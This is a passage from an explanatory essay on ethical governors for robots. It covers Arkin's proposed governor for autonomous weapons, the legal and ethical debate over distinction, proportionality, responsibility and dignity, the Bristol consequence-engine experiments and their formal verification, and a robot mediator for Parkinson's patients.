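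The survey is also a poor measure of the crimes that Arkin most wanted to prevent. He defines an atrocity as killing a civilian, or a fighter who has surrendered or been wounded. The 10% figure covers broken property, punches and kicks, and most of the other figures concern attitudes. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that is a better measure of such killings. All the men who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had murdered noncombatants or helped to murder them. But that result combines witnesses with killers, so if thirty men saw one murder, all thirty would count.

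No robot took part in either study. MHAT IV can support the claim that soldiers often fall short and gives some support to the claim that anger makes them behave worse. It cannot show that a robot would do better, because a robot may kill civilians for reasons that never affect a soldier, such as a fault in its image recognition.

The survey also suggested remedies that don't involve robots. The team found that good sergeants and corporals were the key to the troops' mental health, and recommended longer breaks between deployments. The Army later gave more attention to battlefield ethics in its courses for junior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. A fair test of Arkin's hypothesis would compare robots with troops who have had that training and rest.

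### Compassion and refusal

In November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with a clinic at Harvard Law School. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. *Losing Humanity* discussed Arkin's governor and concluded that robots would appear unable to obey the laws of war even with such a mechanism.

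One of its arguments responded to Arkin's point about emotion. Fear and anger lead soldiers to kill civilians, but compassion also stops them from doing so. Soldiers may even refuse to fire on a crowd of their own people, a risk that a dictator with an army of robots would not face.

The best-known reply was Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). Schmitt headed the international law department at the US Naval War College but wrote in his own name. He accepted that emotions can restrain people but answered that they also "unleash the basest of instincts", citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. The link between anger and mistreatment in MHAT IV supports him. But political leaders organised much of the killing in Rwanda, and obedient machines would have been very useful to them. A governor would have protected the victims only if those leaders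 had left it in place.

Some of Arkin's evidence also helps his critics. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of a group of American soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement in the Second World War, though 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned how Marshall arrived at his figures. But if they are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot would not be. The extra deaths would mostly be of enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to attack. Arkin does not count these deaths as harm in his argument, but someone who cares about all the deaths in a war would.

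### Telling civilians from combatants

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was Arkin's most persistent critic among engineers. From 2007 he argued that robots could not apply the principle of distinction, because their sensors might tell a person from a car but not a civilian from a fighter in civilian clothes. The law gives no definition a programmer could use, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian roughly as anyone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense that soldiers use to work out what people are doing.

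*Losing Humanity* describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise a worried parent and a game, while a robot in the soldier's place might detect only two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

Schmitt replied that Human Rights Watch had confused an unlawful weapon with the unlawful use of a lawful one. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful against troops in the open desert, but Iraq broke the law when it fired them at cities. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully use a robot that cannot recognise civilians if it attacks tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. Schmitt thought such a weapon would need a limit on its range or area of operation to keep it away from civilians.

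Schmitt also accepted, as Sharkey does, that a robot designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. They disagree about whether the technology will ever be good enough and whether existing law can keep inadequate robots out of cities. Schmitt's answer to Sharkey therefore depends on commanders making sound decisions about where to send the robots.

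Schmitt was more optimistic about the technology. Modern sensors can measure an object's shape, speed and material, detect its sound and intercept its communications. A robot could also watch a suspect for hours until he was alone. Schmitt pointed out that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, without reading anybody's intentions. People also make mistakes at close range. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

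The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is serious doubt. Schmitt suggested that a robot could calculate this doubt from sensor data. For example, the probability that a person is a combatant would fall if the sensors detected a child and rise if they detected a weapon. He admitted that these examples were much too simple, and the mother's children show why, since they would trigger both rules. He also admitted that deciding how much doubt should stop an attack would be harder still, because the law allows more doubt in a fierce battle than in a quiet street. He left that decision to human operators.

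Arkin did not claim to have solved any of this, and his article lists better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. His main reply was to restrict where the robots would fight. In an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), he said that software could not capture all the laws of war, and he recommended using such robots only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper. He also said they should be used in intense wars between states, not in modern counter-insurgency.

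This restriction would remove many of Sharkey's hardest cases, though a building in a city can still have a family in it. It also weakens the comparison with soldiers, because Arkin's best evidence of human failure comes from the sort of war in which he would not use the robots. The troops in MHAT IV were fighting a counter-insurgency in Iraq, among civilians they could not easily tell from the enemy. Arkin would need figures on how soldiers behave in wars between regular armies, where misconduct towards civilians may be less common because fewer civilians are often nearby.

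The dispute over distinction has continued. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand what the principle requires. In *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Heller responds to critics who thought him too optimistic about technology.

### Judging proportionality

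Proportionality is a harder problem than distinction, because even perfect sensors would not solve it. A robot could accurately count the people in a building and still be unable to determine whether killing them would be excessive. *Losing Humanity* argued that the test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgement involved.

Schmitt separated estimating civilian casualties from judging whether an attack is lawful. American forces already had a standard procedure for the estimate, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians were inside them. He saw no reason why a robot could not do this about as well. But the procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer then weighs the expected deaths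 against the military advantage.

Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage well. He suggested that people set a cautious maximum of civilian harm for each kind of target, which the robot could then adjust within limits. The robot might accept more civilian harm to destroy a tank in a large formation than one on its own, and less if the tank was driving away from the front. This resembles the table in Arkin's prototype, which also required a person to rate the target's importance.

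In both proposals, people judge proportionality in advance and a machine applies their judgement, so neither shows that a machine can judge proportionality itself. Schmitt argued in defence that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect, and that people in combat also fail to foresee everything. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015), the legal scholar Crootof likewise thought the important question was how to regulate the use of these weapons, not whether they were unlawful in themselves.

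An officer who overvalues a target may order one wrongful attack. If a staff lawyer approves too high a limit for tanks, every robot with that limit in its software will make the same mistake until somebody notices. But a single correction would then fix all the robots, whereas officers would have to be corrected individually.

### Who is responsible?

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict it, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to hold either responsible.

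Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He considered who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose wrong targets, and they cannot control it after they hand it over. The machine, not the commander, chose the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought a just war requires that somebody can take responsibility for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

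Arkin's responsibility advisor was one reply. His group also ruled out learning during a mission, the feature that had worried Matthias. Arkin told Weng that the group had feared a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. Fixed software can still react unexpectedly to a scene that nobody tested, but the robot's behaviour would not drift during the mission.

Schmitt thought the argument for a responsibility gap rested on a false premise. A programmer who writes software to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator who knowingly sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town is also guilty, as is a commander who knew of the plan and did nothing. These cases probably include most of the serious abuses people fear.

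Sparrow had a different case in mind. Suppose the programmers tested the robot properly, the operator followed the rules and the commander had good reason to trust it, but it still attacked a wedding. On Schmitt's account, nobody has committed a crime. Schmitt could answer that the same is true when a carefully maintained missile loses guidance and hits a house. Sparrow would say that the missile failed, whereas the robot selected the wedding as its target. Schmitt's answer seems stronger the more the robot is limited to following written rules, as Arkin's is, because its choice of target is then much more like a malfunction.

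Human Rights Watch was also concerned that the law would deter fewer crimes if courts could not punish anyone for what a robot does. The concern is valid, but the right comparison is with the accountability that exists now, which is often poor. Many of the troops surveyed for MHAT IV did not say they would report a comrade who killed an innocent person. A robot that records everything could provide evidence that those troops would have withheld, if the army that owns the recording releases it.

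### Dignity

All these objections would weaken if robots improved, but in 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro made one that would not. He argued that killing a person is justified only if a human being has considered whether that person should die. In his view, a machine can sort people into targets and non-targets but cannot understand what a life is worth, so when it kills someone, nobody has made that decision. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, argued similarly in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that leaving such decisions to machines treats people as objects.

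Most replies point to how people already die in wars. A gunner who shells a trench five miles away doesn't consider the soldiers in it individually, and a pilot who fires at a dot on a radar screen knows very little about who is inside the aircraft. If these deaths don't violate dignity, it is hard to see why a robot's attack on the same trench would. Asaro could answer that the gunner at least decides to fire on that trench at that moment, but a commander who sends a robot to attack one particular trench has made almost the same decision. The dignity argument is much stronger against a robot that roams a large area for days and picks its own targets by category.

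If a robot would kill one villager in an attack where soldiers would kill three, the villagers would presumably choose the robot, whatever they thought about dignity. Defenders of the dignity objection can reply that some things are wrong even if they save lives, as many people believe about torture. A governor can't settle this disagreement, because even if it reduced wrongful deaths, the decision to fire would still be the output of a program.

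### Harm per attack and total harm

Arkin and Schmitt both compare a robot with a soldier, or with another weapon, in the same attack. The laws of war encourage this comparison because they regulate each attack separately. They put no limit on how many lawful attacks an army may carry out. But the harm in a war depends on both:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{number of attacks} \times \text{average harm per attack}$$

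In this invented example, an army uses an armed robot without a governor in 100 attacks, which kill an average of two civilians each. Engineers then add a governor that halves the deaths in each attack. Because commanders and the public trust the robot more, the army uses it three times as often.

| | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a governor | 100 | 2 | 200 |
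| With a governor | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Even if a governor works as intended, total deaths can rise if the weapon is used more often. If the governor halves the deaths in each attack, the total rises whenever the number of attacks more than doubles, and if attacks triple, total deaths rise by half. If it prevents 90% of the deaths, attacks would have to increase more than tenfold before the total rose. Increased use could therefore easily outweigh the benefit of a mediocre governor, but would be much less likely to outweigh that of a very good one.

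In the table, all 200 extra attacks are assumed to be additional to what the army would have done anyway, but some might replace attacks with cruder weapons. Suppose 100 of them replace artillery attacks that would have killed three civilians each. The army then kills 300 people with the governed robot, compared with 500 without it (200 with the old robot and 300 with artillery). In this example, the governed robot reduces the total if at least 34 of the extra attacks replace artillery, and increases it if fewer do.

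Whether governed weapons reduce total harm therefore depends largely on facts about armies and governments that a simulation of the governor cannot provide. Critics have suggested three ways in which the weapons could be used more often or the governor could fail to restrain their use.

**Easier wars.** A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Most participants in the survey by Arkin's group expected robots to have this effect, though the survey measured only opinion. Arkin also says that the military attractions of autonomous systems, including lower cost, longer endurance, faster attacks and immunity to chemical weapons, help drive their deployment. This is some indirect evidence that armies would use robots a great deal. But these are reasons to use robots more in a war that has already started, and a government may still have many other reasons not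 to start one.

The usual reply is that every weapon that protects its user has this effect, including armour and long-range artillery. Schmitt adds that the law does not require soldiers to take risks and that it protects combatants as well as civilians. Both points are correct, and an army would be wrong to endanger its soldiers just to make war less attractive. But the effect could still be large, even though robots share it with other weapons.

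A robot built with a governor could be used without it, because the aircraft, weapons and targeting software would all still work. Arkin described the governor to Weng as "a bolt on component at the end of the existing system", which makes it easy to add and probably not very hard to remove. An army might leave it out because it slows the robot down or rules out too many targets. A country that bought or copied the robot might never install it. The group's prototype was not meant for the field, so there was no record of how real users would treat a governor. The argument that they might go without it rests on the design and on what is known about the users, some of whom already ignore the laws of war.

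Schmitt dismissed the idea that robots would "go rogue" but accepted that an enemy or a hacker might take control of one. Protection against tampering would help prevent this, but it would not stop the weapon's lawful owner from ordering a version without the governor. A determined government could build such a weapon without Arkin's research, however, because most of the difficult engineering is in the rest of the robot. The research would add to the harm only if it led to more weapons or led to them sooner.

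A governor might make autonomous weapons seem legitimate. Politicians who would never approve a "killer robot" might approve one with an artificial conscience, even if that conscience had worked only in a simulator. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because nobody can observe what the same politicians would have decided if Arkin had never published.

In the debate of 2012 and 2013, Schmitt argued that banning autonomous weapons might be irresponsible, because a ban could deprive commanders of a way to reduce civilian deaths. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say whether the weapons would reduce them. His argument against a ban depends only on the possibility of something like a working governor. The same uncertainty could equally support waiting, since the weapons might instead increase civilian deaths.

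### A ban, a moratorium or a directive

In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which demanded a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Heyns made a milder proposal in his report the following month, calling on states to adopt national moratoria, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. In November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject.

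Arkin sided with Heyns in a short 2013 article, supporting a moratorium until it was clear whether the technology could meet the standards of international law and protect civilians. He opposed an immediate ban because it would end the research that might answer the question, but he said he would not object to a ban if the research failed. This position is consistent with his hypothesis, which was always about what robots might eventually do. He also conceded more to his critics than they often acknowledge, since under a moratorium no army could have fielded the weapons in the meantime.

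A moratorium would be most useful with an agreed condition for ending it. Arkin's standard is that robots should behave better than soldiers in battle. A robot could meet that standard and still increase total harm if armies used it much more often. To address the critics' concerns, the test would also have to cover how often states expected to use the weapons, who else would get them and whether the governor could be made difficult to remove.

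The United States chose to regulate autonomous weapons. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in the same month that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The directive defines autonomous weapons essentially as the ICRC does, and includes those that a human supervisor can override. It required designers to leave the people in charge of a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not specify how much judgment was appropriate, so the phrase could cover both an officer who approves each shot and one who approves a mission lasting several hours.

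Many of the directive's requirements concerned ordinary engineering and training. Anderson and Waxman (2017), two American law professors, quote its aim of minimising failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning unintended attacks. Schmitt reports that the weapon had to finish its attacks within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. It needed protection against tampering and controls that a trained operator could understand. Operators had to know its limits, including how an enemy might exploit them, and the people who authorised or operated it had to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Most new kinds of lethal autonomous weapon also needed senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

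The directive did not require an ethical governor. It left people responsible for applying the law and called for machines that behaved predictably enough for them to do so. This avoided much of the difficulty of coding distinction and proportionality, and made it clearer whom investigators should question after an unlawful attack. But like Arkin's design, it covered how a weapon behaved once an army had decided to use it, and set no limit on how many such weapons the army could buy. According to guidance for officials that Schmitt quotes, the department then had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except human-supervised systems to defend crewed vehicles and bases.

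## 2014–2018: ethical governors for civilian robots

Arkin's governor relied on a veto, but that is not always enough for a robot in a home or hospital, where somebody may get hurt while the robot stands still. From 2014, groups in Bristol and Atlanta built governors that could make a robot intervene.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a running simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. It works in a loop:

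1. A tracking system supplies the positions and directions of the robot and the people near it. The engine also has a map of the hazards.
2. The engine takes one of the robot's possible next actions and simulates what would happen to the robot and to each person if the robot carried it out.
3. An evaluator gives each predicted outcome a danger score.
4. When the engine has tried every action, a set of safety and ethical rules compares the scores and passes the preferred actions to the robot's ordinary control software.

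The engine runs alongside the control software, so the robot still works without it.

In the paper's example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and she falls in |
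| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and she falls in |

Under the selection rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the person would be equally safe whatever it did. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here going right gives the woman a 4 and every other action gives her a 10, so the robot goes right and collides with her, although two other actions carried no risk to itself. If she were going to fall in whatever the robot did, all her scores would be 10, which also counts as "equally safe", and the robot would take an action that was safe for itself.

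Winfield and his co-authors noted that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, though the robot sometimes has to break the law's first clause (do not injure) to satisfy its second (do not allow harm through inaction). They did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

The rule ignores how much the person gains. A robot that followed it literally would drive into the hole to lower somebody's danger from 1 to 0. It also treats the forecast as certain, which is a more serious problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the woman would fall in if nobody stopped her. Taking the scores at face value, leaving her alone costs her $10p$ on average and the collision costs her 4, so the collision is good for her only if

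$$10p > 4, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.4$$

Most people who walk towards a hole in the pavement notice it, so a robot that bumped into all of them would do more harm than good, even if it saved the few who were looking at their phones. The scores were only illustrative, but any sensible scale would produce some threshold of this kind, which the rule lacks.

### Experiments with one and two "humans"

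The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One robot, A (for Asimov), had the engine, and another, H, played the human. They moved around an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square, which A could detect and H could not. A's goal lay beyond the hole. H drove straight at the hole, but it used infrared sensors to detect obstacles and turn away from them.

An external motion-capture system tracked the robots, and A's simulator ran on a separate laptop. Every half second the simulator tried about 30 actions, mostly driving to different points, and simulated the next ten seconds for each. To rank so many actions, the team replaced the simple rule with a formula that favoured points near A's goal and, when H was in danger, gave more weight to points near H.

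When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. In every run with H present, A left its route, drove into H's path and triggered H's collision avoidance, so that H turned away from the hole. A then continued to its goal. The rescue depended on H swerving to avoid A, which a person distracted by a phone may not do.

Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the team wanted to report something more interesting than a robot that worked. They added a second "human", H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the results were as follows:

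| "Humans" saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, A had enough time to save one of the two robots, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other when it detected that danger too, and arrived too late for either. The engine made a new choice every half second and kept no memory of the last one, so A could abandon a rescue it had begun. In the better runs, small differences in the robots' positions and starting times meant that the engine detected one danger first, and A was already on its way when the engine detected the other. A saved both robots in three runs, when it deflected the first quickly enough to reach the second.

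The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but decided that such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That would be a good reason not to program "save children first", but it is a weaker reason not to fix the dithering. The robot could finish the rescue it has started unless the other person is in much greater danger, or toss a coin, without ranking the people themselves. Letting two people fall when the robot could have saved one is hard to justify under almost any moral theory. The failures therefore reveal a fault in the control software more than a moral dilemma. They also don't show how often A would fail in ordinary use, because the team deliberately balanced the two dangers.

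### The ethical layer on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, turned the engine into a separate layer that engineers could add to many kinds of robot. It has four modules:

- **Generation** proposes actions of its own, in addition to those from the robot's controller.
- **Prediction** works out where each action would leave the robot and the person.
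- **Evaluation** scores those outcomes against ethical rules and can forbid an action or order the robot to take one.
- **Interpretation** explains the decision to the people nearby. The pair did not build this module for their experiments.

The researchers used two Nao humanoids, one of which played the human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with a small table at each of two locations. They could declare one location dangerous for each experiment. The ethical robot walked at up to 8 cm a second and the "human" at 3 cm a second, which gave the ethical robot time to intercept it. Both robots stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other.

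About once a second, the layer worked out which table the "human" was facing and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. It then considered five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along the predicted path. For each one it predicted where both would finish, and gave each of them a safety score

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the final distance from the danger in metres. Someone who ends up at the dangerous table scores 0.08 and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. A person whose score was 0.75 or below counted as in danger, which means a predicted finish within about 36 cm of the table.

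If the person was safe and had given no order, the layer added the two scores together. In every other case it counted only the person's score. It took control only when the best option beat the worst by more than 0.2. The same software then produced the priorities of Asimov's three laws:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot is heading for the dangerous table, and the person stands still | Went to the safe table instead |
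| The same, but the person has ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The person is walking towards danger, and the robot has business elsewhere | Blocked the person's path, then went on its way |
| The same, but the person has ordered the robot to the other table | Blocked the person's path first, then obeyed |

The layer has no rule in favor of obedience. Once the person gives an order, the layer leaves the robot's own safety out of its scoring. Since the person is standing still, every option then scores the same, so the layer does not interfere and the controller carries out the order.

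A governor that can only veto would have failed in the third situation. The robot planned to walk to a safe table, which breaks no rule, so the governor would have approved the plan and the person would have walked into danger. The ethical layer considers actions that the controller never proposed and compares how each would affect the person. Arkin's governor could also look for alternatives, such as another release point for a bomb, but only after the control software had proposed an attack.

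Vanderelst and Winfield also wanted the evaluation module to request better options when all the existing ones were bad. If the robot was about to open a door into somebody, for instance, the layer might generate the option of giving a warning first. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers at Bristol were still working on this two years later.

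When the designers sent two "humans" towards two dangerous tables at different speeds, the robot unexpectedly went to the slower one, which was in less immediate danger. It would usually be better to stop the faster one and then go back for the other. But the layer compared single actions, not sequences, and stopping a slow walker far from the table probably produced a slightly better total. The faster "human" walked at the robot's speed, so the robot might not always have caught it anyway. The designers still accepted that people could regard the behaviour as unethical.

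### What kind of ethics this is

Both Bristol designs judge actions by their results. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for this: a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. This suits physical hazards such as holes and collisions, but Vanderelst and Winfield thought the same layer could also manage the Andersons' medicine reminders, with a health worker or a database supplying the expected harm of a missed dose. The robot would keep reminding the patient while that harm was above a threshold.

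But the patient's right to refuse makes that case difficult, and a simulation cannot show whether she has thought about her refusal. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation does not work for assessing risks to free will and is unlikely to be enough for assessing risks to privacy within a family. They suggest that a robot might first have to ask. For example, a home-support robot could check that a smoker knows the dangers and, if so, let him smoke undisturbed.

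Some critics say that these robots are not ethical, only safe in a wider range of situations. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, reply with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. Bystanders would call this good as well as safe, because of the passer-by's intention. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that a robot embodies its designers' intentions. By that reasoning, a mower that stops when someone lifts it would also be ethical, because its designer meant well, yet few people would call it that. They also quote a better defence from a moral philosopher, who said they could claim that the robot was "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". The experiments support this modest claim. It doesn't depend on whether the robot's values are good, and the same machinery can serve selfish ends.

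### Proving that the robot chooses correctly

Vanderelst and Winfield thought designers could catch surprises such as the slow-walker rescue through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already tried this on the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They used a model checker, a tool that searches every possible run of a program for one that breaks the property.

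They first rewrote the engine as a short program with a strict order of priorities. For each action $a$, the program adds up the severity of everything it predicts will happen to humans, which gives a total $S_{human}(a)$. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

$$\{\,a \in A : S_{human}(a) \le S_{human}(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A\,\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions. The governor then repeats the step for the robot, using only the remaining actions. The outcomes, from worst to least bad, are therefore a human in the hole, a human in a collision, the robot in the hole and the robot in a collision.

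This order is stricter than most people would want. If the simulator counted brushing against somebody's sleeve as a collision, the robot would fall into the hole to avoid it. Dennis and colleagues named as a limitation that the program could not rank a disaster for the robot as worse than a trivial harm to a person. The program also judged an outcome as equally bad in every context.

To check the program's choices in isolation, they removed the arena and gave the program four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of the four bad outcomes, which gives 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four together. The model checker covered them all. The main property they proved was that the program never selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar properties for the lesser harms.

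The proof is much stronger evidence about the program's choices than 33 runs with e-pucks, because the model checker tried every combination. But the model checker also supplied the predicted outcomes, so the proof covers only the step from prediction to action. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, the program's choice can satisfy the property and she can still fall in. Bringsjord's hospital robots had the same weakness. The proof also applies to the rewritten program, not to the formula that steered the e-pucks, although Dennis and colleagues say the formula would behave the same way with suitable weights.

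They also built a small world around the program, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could cross the grid in a single move, but only in a straight line. The team could not prove that no human ever fell in, but they did prove that whenever the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall.

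In the same world, the second human fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The two results are compatible because there was usually no safe path. On its first move, before anybody was in danger, the robot always went to the safe square nearest its goal, a far corner. From there, the hole lay between it and the second human. The program looked only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move would make a later rescue impossible. The 72% comes from a very crude model and is not an estimate for real robots, but it shows that a robot can satisfy a proof about its choices and still fail to protect somebody most of the time.

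Dennis and Fisher describe a related system called ETHAN, which chooses between emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft. Each plan comes with a list of the principles it would violate, such as avoiding collisions or obeying the rules of the air. The researchers proved that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if all the other plans are worse. Here too, the proof assumes that the lists are correct.

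### A governor for conversations

Arkin's group in Atlanta applied the governor to patient care. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which leaves them with a blank expression known as facial masking. Their carers may misread them as cold or uninterested, and the relationship suffers. *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease using Robot co-Mediators* described a five-year project to have a robot mediate between patient and carer, using the ethical architecture that Arkin had developed for the military.

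The mediator has two parts. An adaptor, descended from the one that calculated guilt, compares the patient's estimated shame with the carer's estimated empathy and responds to a mismatch with subtle movements. The intervening ethical governor is for more extreme moments. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, gave it six rules:

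| Rule | When it applies | What the robot may say or do |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now", with a calming hand gesture |
| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | The same |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" | The same |
| Silence | The patient says nothing, or is very quiet, for a set time | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
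| Leaving | A pressure sensor detects nobody in the patient's seat for a set time | Asks the patient to come back, and points to the therapy area |
| Danger | The situation matches a risk in the patient's records | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now" |

The governor compares sensor data with stored rules much as the military one does, but it has to choose an action rather than only decide whether to permit an attack. Each rule therefore leads to a set of spoken and gestural responses, from which the governor picks at random. If a patient swears while reaching for a medicine that is dangerous for him, the robot speaks the safety warning, because safety has the highest priority. It may add a calming gesture if its arms are free. If one intervention has failed to stop a behaviour, the governor tries another.

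Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical guides that were not about Parkinson's disease. The three rules about anger come partly from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. The rule about silence may not suit Parkinson's patients, because the disease often makes people speak softly. The robot might ask a patient why he is so quiet when he is talking as loudly as he can, which would not protect his dignity.

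The first five rules also apply only to the patient, not to a carer who shouts, swears or walks out, though the project exists because carers misjudge patients. The rule about leaving describes staying until the end as the patient's obligation. MedEthEx gave great weight to a competent patient's refusal, and a patient who leaves is refusing too. The robot only asks him to come back, so the practical harm is small, but the designers seem to have adopted the carer's view of the session.

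The rule about danger is better. Winfield and colleagues describe a version in which a health adviser asks the patient to take a medicine, and the robot warns that the patient has reacted badly to it before. The robot protects the patient from the adviser's mistake by giving information that the adviser can check.

Before any public test, an occupational therapy specialist in Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules. The specialist wanted safety to come first, asked for more use of patients' medical records and warned against robot remarks that blamed the patient. Shim and Arkin changed the design accordingly.

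The group then put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed it in staged situations. According to the project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. The page reports that the interviews produced ideas for better rules but gives no ratings. Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that the group had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients and hoped to do so in the last year of the grant. The viewers could judge whether the robot seemed polite, but were much less able to judge whether a patient with a masked face would feel supported or embarrassed when a machine corrected him in front of his carer.

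### How these designs differ from a lethal-force governor

The three designs share the idea of a separate component with explicit rules, but they need quite different things from the software around them.

| | Arkin's military governor | Consequence engine and ethical layer | Intervening governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | An attack that the robot proposes | Everything the robot could do next | How two people are behaving |
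| What it predicts | The damage from a weapon | Where people will go and whether they will come to harm | Very little, since it mostly reacts to behaviour that has already begun |
| Where the rules come from | The laws of war and a mission's orders | The engineers, who borrowed Asimov's laws | Clinical guides, revised by a specialist |
| What it does if no rule calls for action | Blocks the attack | Lets the robot continue its task | Says nothing |

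The military governor can predict a bomb's effect on a building fairly well if it has the building's location. The Bristol robots had to predict how people would move, and they assumed that people walk in straight lines. This assumption was adequate for the e-puck that stood in for a person, because it was programmed to drive straight ahead.

Each design also fails differently. The army loses a target if Arkin's governor overestimates the damage, and civilians die if it underestimates it. If a consequence engine misses a danger, the person is usually no worse off than if the robot had not been there. A false alarm is worse, because the robot then blocks or hits somebody who was safe. This hardly matters with an e-puck, but a heavy robot in a care home could knock over a frail resident. The engine repeats its prediction every half second, so a robot that has set off by mistake can still turn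 back. This is an advantage over the military governor, since an aircraft cannot recall a bomb. When the mediator makes a mistake, somebody hears an unnecessary remark, which is a small harm unless it happens all the time.

Care robots have no equivalent of the laws of war, and Arkin told New Scientist in 2014 that military robots might be the easier place to start. The Bristol group used Asimov's laws only for demonstration and expected each kind of work to need its own rules. The Andersons continued to consult ethicists. Their later program, GenEth, learned principles from ethicists' verdicts on cases, and the Andersons then asked a panel of five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most disputed topic was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had begun with in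 MedEthEx.

Winfield and colleagues knew of only five demonstrations of ethical robots, including their own, GenEth and the Parkinson's mediator. In the other two, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to respond to an attack with violence, and another robot refused an instruction that would have damaged it. The researchers described all five as far from practical use, in part because a robot outside the laboratory would have to recognise on its own that a person was at risk. It would also have to take into account the person's frailty and any nurse who might already be helping.

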